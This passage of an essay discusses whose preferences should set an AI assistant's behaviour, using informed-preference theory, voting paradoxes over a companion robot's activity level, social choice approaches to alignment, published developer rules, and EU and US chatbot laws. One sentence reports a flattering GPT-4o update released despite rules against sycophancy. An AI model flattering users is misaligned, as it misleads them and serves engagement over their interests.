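Someone who thinks preferences are what matter could accept most of these examples and still reject the conclusion. The gambler prefers to have the site blocked when thinking clearly about tomorrow. A student who knew how badly the plain tutor's users did in their exam might prefer hints. On this view, the norms of a good assistant are rules of thumb for giving people what they would want if they were better informed. If a norm conflicted with a person's informed preference, it is hard to see why anyone should follow the norm.

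Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the philosophical basis of this reply. He argues that people are better off when they get what they prefer on the basis of accurate information and careful judgement. He doesn't require ideal preferences, the ones a person would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that a full-information standard is unworkable, but Fumagalli's standard is less demanding, and how much information it requires can vary with the person and the choice.

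Fumagalli also thinks researchers can often identify these preferences by studying people's actual and hypothetical choices, and by asking factual questions to check whether people understood the options. He discusses a method from the economists Bernheim and Rangel, which counts one option as better for a person only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. The method lets researchers discount choices that rest on a demonstrable mistake.

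If a driver always picks Chill over Hurry, regardless of their order in the menu, then by this method Chill is better for that driver. If the driver picks whichever comes first, the method does not determine which is better. It would also discount a choice of Hurry by someone who had misread the label.

The reply works well for many settings that affect only the user. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution, because people's values can change without their learning any new facts. Someone with no interest in music may take up the piano to please a friend and find a year later that it matters more to them than their job. They may have been equally well informed before and after, so we can't decide which preferences an assistant should have served by asking which were informed. The problem is worse if the assistant caused the change.

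Fumagalli's theory is also mainly about what makes one person's life go better, and it largely sets aside how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. A driver can fully understand the risk to pedestrians and still prefer to speed. The more people a setting affects, the less we can rely on any one person's informed preference, and the more we need norms that those people could accept. For the smaller question of how an assistant should talk to its only user, informed preference seems the better guide.

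### A vote over a companion robot

If several people have a claim over one setting, they could vote on it. For example, a resident, a daughter and a nurse might have to agree on how active a companion robot should be.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Low | Medium | High |
| Daughter | High | Low | Medium |
| Nurse | Medium | High | Low |

They compare the levels two at a time:

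- Low beats medium, because the resident and the daughter prefer it.
- Medium beats high, because the resident and the nurse prefer it.
- High beats low, because the daughter and the nurse prefer it.

The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each person's ranking is consistent. Whichever skill level the group chooses, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

The result would depend on who arranged the voting, because the level left out of the first vote always wins. If the first vote is between low and medium, low wins and then loses to high, so the daughter gets her first choice. If the first vote is between medium and high, the resident gets low. If it is between high and low, the nurse gets medium.

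A better voting rule won't remove the problem altogether. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any rule for combining people's rankings must either make one person a dictator or break at least one of three reasonable conditions. The conditions are that the rule always gives a consistent group ranking, follows any unanimous preference, and ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two.

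Rules that relax one of these conditions can disagree, so the choice of rule can decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each pick a different winner.

The cycle in the robot example depends on the daughter's unusual ranking. She likes medium least, perhaps because she thinks the robot should either be proper company or leave her mother in peace. Suppose instead that she likes each level less the further it is from her favorite, so she ranks high first, medium second and low last. Medium then beats low with the votes of the daughter and the nurse, and beats high with the votes of the resident and the nurse.

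This holds generally for options along a scale. If everyone has a favorite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction, then the median favorite (the middle one when the favorites are put in order) wins a majority vote against every other level. Against any lower level, the person with the median favorite and everyone with a higher favorite vote for the median, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to any higher level.

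The median also gives people no reason to exaggerate. Suppose the resident wants the robot to start 2 conversations a day, the nurse wants 5 and the daughter wants 8. Both the average and the median are 5. If the daughter asks for 17, the average rises to 8, the number she wanted, but the median stays at 5. Conitzer and colleagues describe the same advantage for ratings of a chatbot's answers.

Even so, medium may be the wrong setting. The daughter goes home after her visit and the nurse after the shift, but the resident has to live with the robot. Each of the three has one vote, although the resident has far more at stake. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers might sometimes have reason to weight people's input unequally. But if the resident's vote outweighed the other two combined, she would be deciding for herself, and it would be more honest to call it her decision than a vote.

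If the resident decides how active the robot is, the nurse could still object to extra charging, and the daughter could still ask for a livelier robot during her own visits. Each of them can decide the part that mostly affects them, and they can reserve voting for matters that affect all three about equally.

### Limits, votes and public deliberation

Kirk and colleagues propose dividing such decisions for language models into three tiers, in which nobody at a lower tier may break a rule from a higher one. The law forbids some outputs, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each developer sets its own limits, so one might allow a model that takes extreme political positions while another does not. Within those limits, users choose freely, for example the style of answers, how hard they are to read and what the model remembers.

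This matches the case for letting drivers choose a driving style below a speed limit, and it would give the resident control over the robot's chatter. But the middle tier gives developers a lot of discretion, and Kirk and colleagues accept that developers may set the limits partly for profit. The scheme also assumes that each system has one user, so it doesn't say what to do when a resident, a daughter and a nurse all want to choose within the permitted range.

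Conitzer and colleagues would use social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into a group decision. Developers already combine preferences when they train a model on many people's feedback, but mostly without stating a rule. Conitzer and colleagues want them to choose the rule openly. For example, a developer could ask a jury to rank several answers, combine the rankings by a stated method and train the model on the result. It could also build separate systems for groups with very different views.

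Choosing the voting rule carefully matters because the list of options can change the result. In one of their examples, 52% of a group want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48% at an Indian one. Then someone lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant separately. Its supporters split evenly, 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins. A developer could cause the same problem by offering two nearly identical lively modes and one quiet one. Some rules avoid this problem, but the one that standard training methods implicitly use does not. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys further work on when such methods violate the conditions expected of a fair voting rule.

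Voting takes people's preferences as they are, whereas in public deliberation a group that represents the wider population hears evidence and discusses it before deciding. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* notes that both Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turn to democratic deliberation as an answer to adaptive preferences. Someone who has never thought of asking for a quieter robot may learn from another participant that it is possible.

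AI companies have mostly tried something simpler. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world judged how its models should behave, and the company changed some of its rules where respondents disagreed with them.

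These trials consulted many more people than the few dozen raters whose use Kirk and colleagues criticize. But participants mainly recorded their own views instead of reasoning with one another, and the companies decided which results to adopt. Deliberation takes too long to use for every setting. It makes most sense for the limits that apply to everybody, where a mistake would affect many people who can't choose something else.

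### What developers' own rules say

The leading AI companies now publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, put the company's own instructions first, then those from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. But OpenAI says users and developers can override most of the guidelines within the limits it sets. Its models should also help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives fairness as one reason for publishing the rules, since people need to understand why an AI system treats them as it does before they can object.

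*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and care about their long-term wellbeing as well as what they want at the moment. It should not flatter them or try to make them dependent on it. Relying on Claude is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who just wants working code doesn't have to learn to write it. But if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account.

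Anthropic's rules therefore combine the two theories. They describe how a good assistant behaves, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, and judge reliance by something close to an informed preference. But the rules don't remove the developer's own interest. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany asks how loyalty to Anthropic might affect Claude's answers to users comparing it with its competitors.

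Published rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. A company can also rewrite its rules at any time, so users who depend on a particular promise have little protection unless the law provides it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similar way. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

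These bans are narrower than they may sound. An assistant that flatters someone into spending an extra hour a day with it would probably not break the law, unless a regulator could show that it used a manipulative technique, distorted the person's decision and was likely to cause them serious harm. The act also rules out a few things regardless of what the user wants. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026), two further bans apply from December 2, 2026, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

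The act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, but this requirement does not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Stand-alone systems include tools for hiring and credit scoring. According to Lewis Silkin, the date for high-risk AI inside regulated products is August 2, 2028. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* gives medical devices and toys as examples. Many general-purpose chatbots will fall into neither group.

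In the United States, several states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support:

| State | In effect from | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| New York | November 5, 2025 | Operators must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly tell users that they are talking to an AI |
| California | January 1, 2026 | Similar safety measures and disclosures, with extra protection for minors |
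| Oregon and Washington | January 1, 2027 | Extend regulation to chatbot design and to techniques for keeping people engaged |

The states also differ in who can enforce their laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that people can sue under California's law, while only the attorney general can enforce New York's. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) adds that people will be able to sue in Oregon and Washington too. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) calls the Oregon and Washington laws a next generation because they cover how operators design chatbots and optimise them for engagement. These laws may therefore do more than disclosure alone to stop developers from profiting at the expense of the user's later self.

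These laws mostly restrict what companies may do to users. They don't entitle a user to choose how talkative or frank a chatbot is, or to keep a version that its maker wants to retire.

The EU's oversight requirement will not give people that right either. It will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. But the organisation using the system will choose those people. In a hospital, a trained member of staff might be able to shut down a robot while the patient beside it could not make it quieter. Even the person overseeing a system may not control its settings, as with Tesla's drivers.

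The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms that recommend content to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A similar rule for companion robots could require a quiet mode that residents can turn on without asking anyone.
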